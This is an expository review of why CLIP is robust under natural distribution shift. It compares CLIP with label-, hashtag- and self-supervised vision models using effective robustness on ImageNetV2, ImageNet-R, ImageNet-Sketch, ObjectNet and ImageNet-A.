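# Distribution-shift robustness of vision models trained without contrastive image-text learning

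## What is being tested, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers have long measured progress at this task with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and a test set collected the same way. A classifier that scores well on that test set usually does considerably worse on pictures of the same kinds of objects that other people collected differently. The change between the two collections is a distribution shift. The shift is *natural* if it arises only from how people collected real images, with no artificial editing such as added noise or blur. In this literature, robustness means maintaining accuracy across such a shift.

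In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text found alongside them on the web. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification. Used this way, it keeps far more of its accuracy under distribution shift than earlier models did. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that ImageNet models usually lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the test set, while CLIP loses 6. They add that no earlier training technique had helped on ImageNetV2 at all. In the slides for a conference talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues list gains of 6 to 74 points across five shifted test sets.

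Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP and calculated, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, that it shrinks the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. CLIP only matched the original ResNet-50, an older network, on ImageNet itself, so its advantage under shift is not a by-product of a higher ImageNet score.

### The data-diversity explanation

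CLIP departed from ordinary classifiers in several respects at once, which leaves several candidate causes. Fang and colleagues examined five:

- the size of the training set
- the distribution of the training images
- the use of language during training
- the use of language at test time, when a user names the classes to CLIP in short phrases called prompts
- the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for scoring matching image-caption pairs above mismatched ones

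According to the data-diversity explanation, CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. Language helps only indirectly, because web images already come with captions and nobody has to sort them into classes first, which makes it easy to train on a much more varied collection.

Their evidence comes mostly from pairs of training runs. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the images and captions as CLIP does and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. They also used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They trained a network on these images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered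 copies of one image, then turned it into a classifier using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full set. Rewording the prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness, and image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no robustness.

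These runs are small next to CLIP, and a classifier with 36% accuracy on ImageNet is far from strong. SimCLR is also a contrastive method, though it contrasts images with images. The evidence against training-set size as an explanation for robustness is limited, because it comes from experiments that randomly discarded parts of a training set, which changed accuracy but not robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments on ImageNet in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and noted that extra data might begin to help only above ImageNet's size. Large vision models trained without matching images to text are therefore a useful test. If CLIP's robustness comes from varied images, these models should be robust in the same way.

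### Effective robustness

Accuracy under shift and the raw drop in accuracy are both poor measures of robustness. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Models that score higher on the ordinary test set also tend to score higher on the shifted one, so a fair comparison has to account for the ordinary score.

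Taori and colleagues did this with a collection of 204 models. Of these, 78 were standard ones: their makers had trained them on ImageNet alone and had taken no special measures for robustness. If one plots each standard model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set, the points fall close to a straight line. The fit is nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 (an r² of 1.00, to two decimals) and good for ObjectNet (0.95). A better architecture moves a model up along the line without lifting it much above. The line therefore gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with a given ImageNet score, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

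$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The accuracy of model *f* is acc₁ on the ordinary test set and acc₂ on the shifted one. The baseline function β predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A model whose shifted accuracy matches this prediction has ρ = 0.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and fit the line to the converted values:

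$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

The slope *a* and intercept *b* are fitted to the standard models only. On this scale, a step from 50% to 60% measures 0.41 and a step from 90% to 95% measures 0.75, although the second step covers half as many percentage points. The larger value is appropriate because going from 90% to 95% removes half the remaining errors, but the scale was chosen mainly because it gave the best linear fits among those tried. To obtain ρ, one converts the prediction back into an ordinary accuracy before subtracting it, so ρ is in percentage points.

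For example, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a Google classifier that used 300 million additional images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model with that score should lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, so β is 79.7%. The classifier loses 7.5 points and scores 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points, while CLIP's advantage on the same test set is about 6 points.

A high ρ can mislead, because a model can raise it by getting worse. Replacing half of a model's answers with random guesses lowers both of its accuracies towards chance, but the gap between them closes faster than it does along the baseline, so ρ rises. Fang and colleagues found that some wordings of CLIP's prompts increased effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in a random classifier would. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report *relative* robustness, the raw change in shifted accuracy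 that a modification brings, and say that a useful method should improve both.

The measure also depends on its reference point. The baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet and scored against ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) mentions later work in which CLIP's advantage largely disappears when YFCC-15M is added as a second reference.

### The five test sets

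The comparisons below use five test sets of unedited images because edited images, though easier to produce, are a poor substitute. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with accuracy on artificially corrupted images (r = 0.24) and had almost no correlation with accuracy under adversarial attack (r = −0.05).

ImageNetV2 is a new test set for ImageNet, made by repeating the original collection procedure with new images. The shift comes from differences in the crowdsourcing. People classify the old and new images about equally well, so an ideal model should lose almost no accuracy.

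ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators chose images because they were renditions, so the style changes but the class stays the same.

ImageNet-Sketch does the same with black-and-white sketches, and it covers all 1,000 classes.

ObjectNet consists of crowdsourced photographs of real objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. A later critic found problems with some of its labels, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he allowed for them.

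ImageNet-A consists of labelled images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. They cover 200 classes and come from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites. This selection creates a kink in the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single line does not fit this pattern, so Taori and colleagues fit one on each side of the kink, and Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots.

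OpenCLIP is a later image-text model and an open reimplementation of CLIP. The zero-shot accuracies below for two sizes of the model give an idea of the scores involved, and come from LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*.

| Test set | What changes from ImageNet | Classes | OpenCLIP H/14 (%) | OpenCLIP G/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 1,000 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | a repeat of the collection | 1,000 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
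| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions | 200 | 89.3 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| ObjectNet | background, rotation, viewpoint | 113 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-A | only images a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 | 59.2 | 69.3 |

Both models score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because picking among 200 classes is easier than picking among 1,000. Taori and colleagues account for this by computing acc₁ on the matching subset of ImageNet classes.

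An average over the five test sets can obscure important differences between them. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain kinds of pictures that ImageNet largely lacks and that a web-scale collection may include in quantity. A model trained on many drawings should do well on them, so the data-diversity explanation is easy to believe there. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain ordinary photographs, and it is much less obvious how a varied training set would help with those.

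### How the models learn, and how they become ImageNet classifiers

The comparison covers four families of models. Label-supervised models learn to predict class labels, and the large ones considered here were trained on JFT, an internal Google collection with noisy labels, one version of which has 300 million images. Hashtag-supervised models learn to predict the tags that users gave their Instagram photographs, and Facebook assembled a billion such photographs. Self-supervised models, such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, learn from images without labels or captions. Contrastive image-text models include CLIP, Google's ALIGN and their successors. *Non-contrastive* here refers to the other three families, whose training did not contrast images with text. SimCLR therefore counts as non-contrastive, even though it contrasts images with each other.

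Contrastive image-text training uses two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in one shared space. Each step takes a batch of *B* image-caption pairs. Write *u*ᵢ for the vector of image *i* and *v*ⱼ for that of caption *j*. The loss for the images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

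where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors and τ is a scaling constant that the model learns. The loss is small when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the rest of the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for captions, and training minimises the average of the two. In CLIP's case each image had to find its own text among 32,768 candidates.

None of these procedures yields an ImageNet classifier directly, so each network needs a *readout* that connects it to the 1,000 classes. There are four kinds. A label map is a hand-made match between the classes a model originally learned and those of ImageNet. Text prompts work for models with a text encoder, which encodes a phrase such as "an image of a lion" for every class. The model then assigns a picture to the class whose encoded phrase is nearest to the encoded picture. A linear probe leaves the network frozen and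 trains a linear classifier on its output with ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on those labels. Label maps and text prompts involve no training on ImageNet.

A prompt classifier and a linear probe are both linear classifiers and differ only in the source of their weights. Crabbé and colleagues write the prompt classifier as a matrix applied to the (normalised) image vector, with one row per class. The text encoder supplies that matrix, whereas a linear probe learns its weights from ImageNet's labels. Running both on a single frozen network therefore comes close to isolating the effect of fitting to ImageNet.

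The readout affects the result. Across five network architectures, Crabbé and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered it, though most of the fine-tuned models kept a sizeable part, and networks trained only on ImageNet had none. A table that compares one model's zero-shot score with another's fine-tuned score therefore mixes the effect of the readout with any effect of the training images or objective.

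### Three explanations and what would separate them

If diverse training images are enough to produce CLIP's robustness, a network trained on JFT or Instagram should lie as far above the baseline trend line as CLIP does, provided that both use the same readout and were trained on comparably varied images. The training method should make little difference.

Another possibility is that robustness requires the image-text objective. Captions describe far more than a class label does, and matching images to them might force a network to represent an object separately from its usual style and setting. If so, non-contrastive models should stay near the line however large and varied their training sets are. The ImageNet-captions experiment shows that the objective is not enough without varied images, but the objective and varied images could both be necessary.

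Another possibility is that robustness comes from not training on ImageNet. In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. A network trained on ImageNet can learn patterns specific to that dataset, which raise its ImageNet score but fail elsewhere. Zero-shot CLIP has no opportunity to do this because it isn't trained on ImageNet. To test the idea, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift did not rise. If this explanation is right, any model evaluated through a label map should look robust, and it should drop towards the line once it is trained on ImageNet.

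| If this is right | Non-contrastive model, diverse images, label map | Same model, linear probe or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse images suffice | far above the line, like zero-shot CLIP | above the line, like CLIP with the same readout |
| The image-text objective is needed | near the line | near the line |
| Avoiding ImageNet training is what matters | far above the line | near the line |

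The truth may well be a mixture of these views. Fine-tuned CLIP retains part of its robustness after training on ImageNet, which rules out the strictest version of the ImageNet-avoidance view.

The comparison to look for is a single network trained on varied images without captions, with its robustness measured both through a label map and after ImageNet training. The published work by Fang and colleagues does not include it. They cross two kinds of training, supervised and contrastive, with two image sources, ImageNet and YFCC, which separates the effect of the objective from that of the images well. But the robust models all trained on YFCC and never on ImageNet, while all the others trained on ImageNet. The robustness could therefore come from the variety of the training images or from the absence of ImageNet.

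Even the right comparison could be ambiguous. If a JFT or Instagram model stayed near the line with both readouts, a defender of the data-diversity explanation could reply that the collection lacked the relevant kinds of image. Outsiders can rarely check this. Taori and colleagues asked the builders of the Instagram set how many artistic renditions it contained, but had no figure by the time they published. Resolving the ambiguity requires training on the same images with different objectives, which is expensive at CLIP's scale. Self-supervised models are also hard to compare because they have neither classes to map nor a text encoder to prompt. Their usual readout is a linear probe trained on ImageNet labels, so they should be compared with a linear probe on CLIP.

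## Surveys of supervised models trained on JFT and Instagram

Several years before CLIP, Google and Facebook were training image classifiers on hundreds of millions of photographs, using class labels or hashtags as targets. If varied images are enough to make a model robust, some of these classifiers should be robust.

### What the two collections contain

The robustness surveys use JFT-300M, a version of Google's private JFT collection with 300 million images. Google later built a version with about 3 billion. Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, point out that the public knows little about how Google collected either version. Google describes the larger version's labels as weak and noisy, but also mentions semi-automatic annotation. Singh and colleagues infer that people helped select and label the images, so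 they count JFT training as supervised.

More is known about the Instagram collections. Facebook first trained networks to predict hashtags on billions of public photographs, although the robustness surveys tested networks trained on about a billion. Singh and colleagues built a later collection, IG-3.6B, starting with hashtags that US users had used more than once. They matched these to entries in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words with the same meaning, so that #dog and #canine became one label. This reduced about 75,000 raw hashtags to about 27,000 labels. They then gathered public images with at least one of these hashtags from users in most countries and used automated filters to remove offensive pictures.

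A few hashtags dominate Instagram, so images were sampled in inverse proportion to the square root of the hashtag's frequency, and images with rare hashtags were repeated about 100 times. One pass through the 3.6 billion distinct images therefore processes about 5 billion samples. The network predicts a probability for every label, and an image with *K* hashtags has a target of 1/*K* for each of them, so a photograph tagged #cat and #sofa has a target of 1/2 for each.

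Hashtags are noisy labels. Some, such as #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, and users don't tag most of what is visible. The captions CLIP learned from are noisy in a similar way, since they are also text that people attached to their images. But a network trained on hashtags has no text encoder.

Singh and colleagues released their trained networks but not the training photographs. The size of their label set varied between experiments because the available images change over time. The number of images is also a poor guide to what a network learns. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the large ViT-H/14 architecture reaches 88.6% accuracy whether it was first trained on IG-3.6B or on JFT-300M, which has a twelfth as many images. These scores are from the ordinary test set, so they show that hashtag training produces strong classifiers but don't measure their robustness to distribution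 shift.

### Small gains on photographs, large ones on renditions

Taori and colleagues assembled 204 models, 30 of which had substantial extra training data. The extra images came from Instagram, JFT-300M, OpenImages, the 100-million-image Flickr collection from which YFCC-15M was drawn, and the full ImageNet, which has 21,841 classes instead of the usual 1,000.

On ImageNetV2, the best models trained on extra data score only slightly above the baseline trend line. Effective robustness is 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, about 1.5 for ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, compared with about 6 for zero-shot CLIP. NoisyStudent used JFT-300M, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same dataset has an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

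The survey also includes several of these architectures trained without extra data, which allows a closer comparison than the headline figures do. The values below are from Taori and colleagues' list of results.

| Network | Extra training images | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | none | 79.31 | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | Instagram, hashtags | 82.69 | 1.59 |
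| ResNet-101 | none | 77.37 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | none | 78.31 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.18 | 2.09 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.13 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT variant) | full ImageNet | 80.40 | −0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | Flickr | 79.23 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | Instagram, semi-supervised | 81.18 | 1.35 |

The Instagram ResNeXt is the clearest success. It scores 3.4 points higher than the ordinary version on ImageNet, and its ρ is 1.9 points higher. In this range the baseline predicts at least one extra point on ImageNetV2 for each extra point on ImageNet, so the Instagram model's ImageNetV2 accuracy must be more than 5 points higher. Most of that gain comes from the model being a better classifier in general.

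The ResNet-152 with the highest ρ is weaker evidence of robustness than its ρ suggests. It is no more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary ResNet-152. Its ρ is higher because it is 2.1 points less accurate on ImageNet, which lowers its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. Its reference describes it as a classifier over 11,000 classes, so its developers may never have refitted it to the standard 1,000, and the lack of refitting could itself have raised ρ.

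ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Two ordinary ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and BN-Inception, reach a ρ of 1.0 with no extra data. A single value of 1.5 would therefore mean little, but the Instagram networks are consistent, with all four hashtag-trained ResNeXts scoring between 1.26 and 1.59. Facebook also released semi-supervised networks, for which a larger network supplied labels, in both Instagram and Flickr versions. For all five architectures that the survey covers in both versions, the Instagram one has the higher ρ, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is some evidence that the choice of images matters, though only the Instagram versions also drew on hashtags.

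The gains are far larger on drawings and other renditions. Networks trained on extra data reach a ρ of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. Instagram networks and EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent lead on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. None of them was trained to match images with text, so the image-text objective is not necessary for large effective robustness on renditions. This is evidence for the data-diversity explanation.

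But a large training set did not guarantee robustness. Several networks trained on the Flickr collection or the full ImageNet have a ρ near or below zero on ImageNet-R. The Flickr result is surprising because training CLIP on YFCC-15M, a subset of that collection, produces robustness. One difference is that the CLIP models classified ImageNet zero-shot, whereas the Flickr networks in the survey were fitted to ImageNet's labels. The Flickr images could therefore be enough to produce robustness that is then lost when a network is fitted to those labels.

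Some models reached a high effective robustness (ρ) on renditions without extra data. An adversarially trained network, which learned from ImageNet images altered to make it fail, had a ρ of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than the corresponding network without adversarial training. Networks in its family score only 62 to 68% on ImageNet, so it is a much weaker classifier than the Instagram networks. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a perturbed image-to-image network, gave a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with another augmentation method. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Several things besides a varied training set evidently raise ρ on ImageNet-R, and a high ρ there is weak evidence of robustness on ordinary photographs.

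Taori and colleagues also compared variants of a single architecture, ResNet-50, to rule out effects of network design. Only variants trained with extra data consistently improved both effective robustness and raw accuracy across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. The improvement was small, and some variants with extra data did not improve at all. They report that a concurrent study of 40 models by Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the same shifts.

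### Removing images from ImageNet

Networks trained on more data differ in many other ways, so Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of removing data. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a half, a quarter, and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet, or about 40,000 images. In a second experiment, they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested every network on the 125 classes that all of them had learned. In both experiments, accuracy changed but the networks moved along the baseline, so their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

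A random half of ImageNet has the same mixture of viewpoints, backgrounds and styles as the whole, so a network trained on it sees fewer examples from the same distribution. Removing classes changes the mixture more, but the remaining photographs still come from the same collection process. Both experiments vary the amount of data but barely change its variety, and neither adds a kind of picture that ImageNet lacks, so both results are consistent with the data-diversity explanation.

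Taori and colleagues suggest that training set size might still matter above ImageNet's scale once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M is evidence against the idea that size alone is enough, since its training set was about 300 times the size of ImageNet and it gained nothing on ImageNetV2. The researchers suspect that the diversity or quality of the labels may also play a part.

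The choice of test set is also a problem. Even training on a billion Instagram images raises ρ by only 1 or 2 points on ImageNetV2, so removing part of ImageNet's 1.28 million images had little chance of producing a detectable effect there. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch would have been more sensitive tests.

### Failures of extrapolation and biases in the data

The contrast between ImageNetV2 and the drawings also appears in a later survey. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) fitted a baseline to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared it with 55 networks pre-trained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the 55 had learned from Instagram images, and some were CLIP-type models, the largest of which had trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the 55 had substantial effective robustness on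 ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNetV2.

That ceiling includes the CLIP-type models. Once ImageNet fine-tuning is applied to everyone, matching images to text brings no large advantage on ImageNetV2, and the Instagram networks in the earlier survey, with values around 1.5, are hardly behind. (The two surveys use different baselines and slightly different scales, so tenths of a point are not comparable.)

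To explain the contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier can fail. It can fail to extrapolate to something absent from its training images, as when a network trained on daytime photographs is tested on pictures taken at night. It can also fail because its training images contain everything relevant but in misleading proportions. If 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, a network may use the setting to tell them apart and do badly on outdoor cats, even though its training images included some. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining on other data can help with extrapolation but does not correct for bias in the fine-tuning data.

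The reasoning is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose a classifier has weights *w* and every fine-tuning image, represented as a vector *x*, lies in a limited subspace *W*. Each step of gradient descent changes *w* by a weighted sum of the training vectors, so it can move *w* only within *W*. Any part of the initial weights that points outside *W* remains exactly as it was. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

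$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where *w*\* depends only on the fine-tuning data and the second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to *W*. Pretraining enters only through that second term.

For example, suppose each image is described by two numbers, the second of which is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. If a network whose weights start at (0, 0) finishes at (3, 0), as it might, a pretrained one that starts at (0, 2) finishes at (3, 2). The two networks give identical outputs on any image (*x*, 0). On a new kind of image such as (−0.5, 1), the first outputs −1.5 and the second 0.5, so they choose opposite classes. Pretraining has changed the classifier's behavior only on unfamiliar images, and whether the change is an improvement depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

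Real networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. Two of their shifts changed only proportions. In one, half the training images had a colour tint that indicated their class, while the test tints were random. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. Two more shifts introduced new kinds of image, either tinted images after untinted training or upside-down images. The team fine-tuned CLIP and a supervised vision transformer and compared both with the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the new kinds of image and almost none to the changed proportions.

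A hair-colour classification test shows that fine-tuning data affects robustness. In a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole set showed very little effective robustness on the group where it did worst. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same CLIP network on 64 images of women, in which every portrait was paired with an edited copy showing the opposite hair colour. The resulting classifier was both accurate and robust. The pretraining was identical, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

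### Does the distinction explain the surveys?

The distinction between extrapolation and dataset bias fits the broad pattern well. Drawings and paintings are largely absent from ImageNet, so a network has to extrapolate to them, and pretraining can help. ImageNetV2 looks like ImageNet, so it requires little extrapolation. The distinction may also explain why zero-shot CLIP gains about 6 points on ImageNetV2 while fine-tuned CLIP-type models gain less than 2, since only the fine-tuned models could have picked up ImageNet's biases.

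There is less direct evidence from natural images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted set, and used its output to estimate how likely each shifted picture was under ImageNet relative to the shifted set. They labeled pictures less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet "out-of-support" and the rest "in-support". On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, pretraining helped far more with the out-of-support pictures, even after they reweighted the pictures to make both groups equally difficult for the baseline networks.

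| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very small in both groups |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | much larger out of support |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | much larger out of support |

The comparison for ImageNet-Sketch therefore rests on 162 in-support images, or about one for every six classes. ImageNetV2 is a bigger problem, because the method puts four fifths of it out of support, where pretraining should help, yet pretraining hardly does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that the set is visually similar to ImageNet and may just contain harder examples. That is plausible, because its in-support and out-of-support images are hard to tell apart by eye. But if so, a low likelihood ratio does not reliably identify new kinds of images, and the split cannot independently test the theory.

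ObjectNet would be a better one. Fewer than 50 of its images counted as in-support, so on this account pretraining has plenty of room to help, even though the images are ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues found networks trained on extra data that were above the baseline there, but they describe the improvements on such datasets as small. So pretraining can help with unfamiliar images, but it isn't guaranteed to. The theory isn't meant to predict which pretraining set will supply the right knowledge. The variety of the pretraining images would explain why the Instagram networks do well on ImageNet-R and the full-ImageNet ones do not, if Instagram supplied renditions or something equally useful, but whether it did is unknown.

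### What varies between released models

These networks rarely differ in only one respect. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent and the JFT-300M ResNet-101 were trained on the same image collection, yet their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by 1.3 points. The first is much larger, with 480 million parameters, and was trained by self-training, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet labels the extra images for the next network. The difference could come from the architecture, the size or the source of the labels.

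Model size alone does not seem to raise ρ. Among the four hashtag-trained Instagram ResNeXts that Taori and colleagues tested, the largest has the lowest value, 1.26. The training recipe does affect ρ. Correcting a mismatch between training and test image resolution raised the largest Instagram network's ImageNet accuracy from 85.4% to 86.3% but lowered its ρ from 1.26 to 0.95. Among networks trained without extra data, EfficientNets trained partly on adversarial images reach values up to 0.75. Effects of this size matter on ImageNetV2, where the whole benefit of a billion photographs is about 1.5 points, but they cannot account for a gain of 29 points on ImageNet-R.

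The more serious limitation is that nearly all the pretrained networks in both surveys were fine-tuned on ImageNet before their robustness was measured. Fine-tuning usually reduces robustness, so a small ρ could mean either that a JFT or Instagram network never had much robustness or that it lost most of it in fine-tuning. Neither survey compares zero-shot CLIP with an Instagram network that has not been trained on ImageNet. This comparison is feasible because the hashtag labels in IG-3.6B come from WordNet, as ImageNet's classes do, so the two sets of labels are straightforward to map.

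## The same network with and without ImageNet training

Keeping one network and changing only its readout avoids most of the problems with surveys. The training images, labels and architecture stay the same, so any change in effective robustness has to come from the readout. In 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* encouraged the makers of the Instagram networks to run this kind of test and find out whether their networks were more robust before fine-tuning. Researchers at Google soon answered the question for JFT.

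### A JFT network that matches CLIP on ImageNetV2

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) examines Big Transfer (BiT) networks, large ResNets that Google had trained to predict JFT labels. When JFT labels were mapped to ImageNet labels instead of training the network on ImageNet, one of these networks had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as the best zero-shot CLIP model, but was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

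The BiT network was trained without captions, a text encoder or a contrastive loss, so none of these can be necessary for CLIP-like robustness on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's effective robustness comes from zero-shot evaluation. The result fits the data-diversity explanation equally well, since JFT is also far larger than ImageNet and presumably more varied. To separate the two explanations, we need to train the same network on ImageNet and measure how much of the robustness remains.

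### What happens during fine-tuning

The team replaced the BiT network's output layer with a new one, trained only that layer on ImageNet labels, and measured accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training set). Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rises at first, peaks, and falls to zero by the end of training. After the peak, accuracy on ImageNetV2 keeps rising, but more slowly than the baseline predicts from the gains on ImageNet.

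Low accuracy alone does not seem to produce the peak, because a network of the same design trained from scratch on ImageNet passes through the same low accuracies and stays on the baseline. Without this comparison, the peak could have been an artefact, since a new output layer starts with random predictions, which can raise ρ.

The rest of the network was frozen, so its features were the same at the peak and at the end. Fitting a linear layer to ImageNet's labels was enough to remove the ImageNetV2 advantage. The near-zero values in the surveys are therefore much weaker evidence about JFT's images than they appear.

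On the other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, the same fully trained BiT network still has positive effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues say they do not know why. For ImageNet-R, the reason may be that fitting to ImageNet's labels leaves intact much of what the network learned about renditions, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' distinction between extrapolation and dataset bias suggests.

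Forgetting the original task does not seem to explain the loss of effective robustness. In a smaller experiment, the team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network did not keep any more of its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection. Starting from the original output layer, with its classes mapped to CIFAR-10's, did not help either.

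The robust networks also make different mistakes from ordinary ones. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. The JFT network at its peak got 237 of these right, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The 237 images come from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they inspected them. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT network's pattern of agreement with other models was ordinary, but CLIP with a linear probe still had a somewhat unusual one. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training and text may contribute to this difference. If so, the training objective affects which images CLIP gets right even where it doesn't increase effective robustness.

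### How much of JFT is needed

Andreassen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data by using BiT networks trained on random fractions of JFT-300M. They recorded the highest effective robustness each network reached on CIFAR-10.1 during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. This peak rises with the amount of JFT data up to about 32 million images, then levels off. They suspect the plateau comes from the training schedule. Every network was pretrained for the same number of steps, so those with more images trained on each image fewer times.

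These fractions mainly vary the number of images, as Taori and colleagues' random fractions of ImageNet did, but here the number did matter. This may be because Taori and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same dataset, whereas here the pretraining images come from a different source. Larger fractions also contain more rare kinds of picture, so the effects of quantity and variety are hard to separate completely.

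The trend is similar when whole datasets are compared. The peak is usually highest after pretraining on JFT, lower after the full ImageNet, and lowest after the standard 1,000-class version, although the smallest BiT network is an exception. A network trained on the full ImageNet and then on the standard version peaks about 1 point lower than one trained only on the full ImageNet. Training on a narrower dataset between pretraining and the final task therefore removes some robustness, even if that dataset isn't the one used for testing.

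All these figures are peak values reached during training, measured on ten classes of tiny photographs. They support the idea that pretraining data matters, but they don't measure how much JFT's variety contributes on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

### JFT and CLIP on all five test sets

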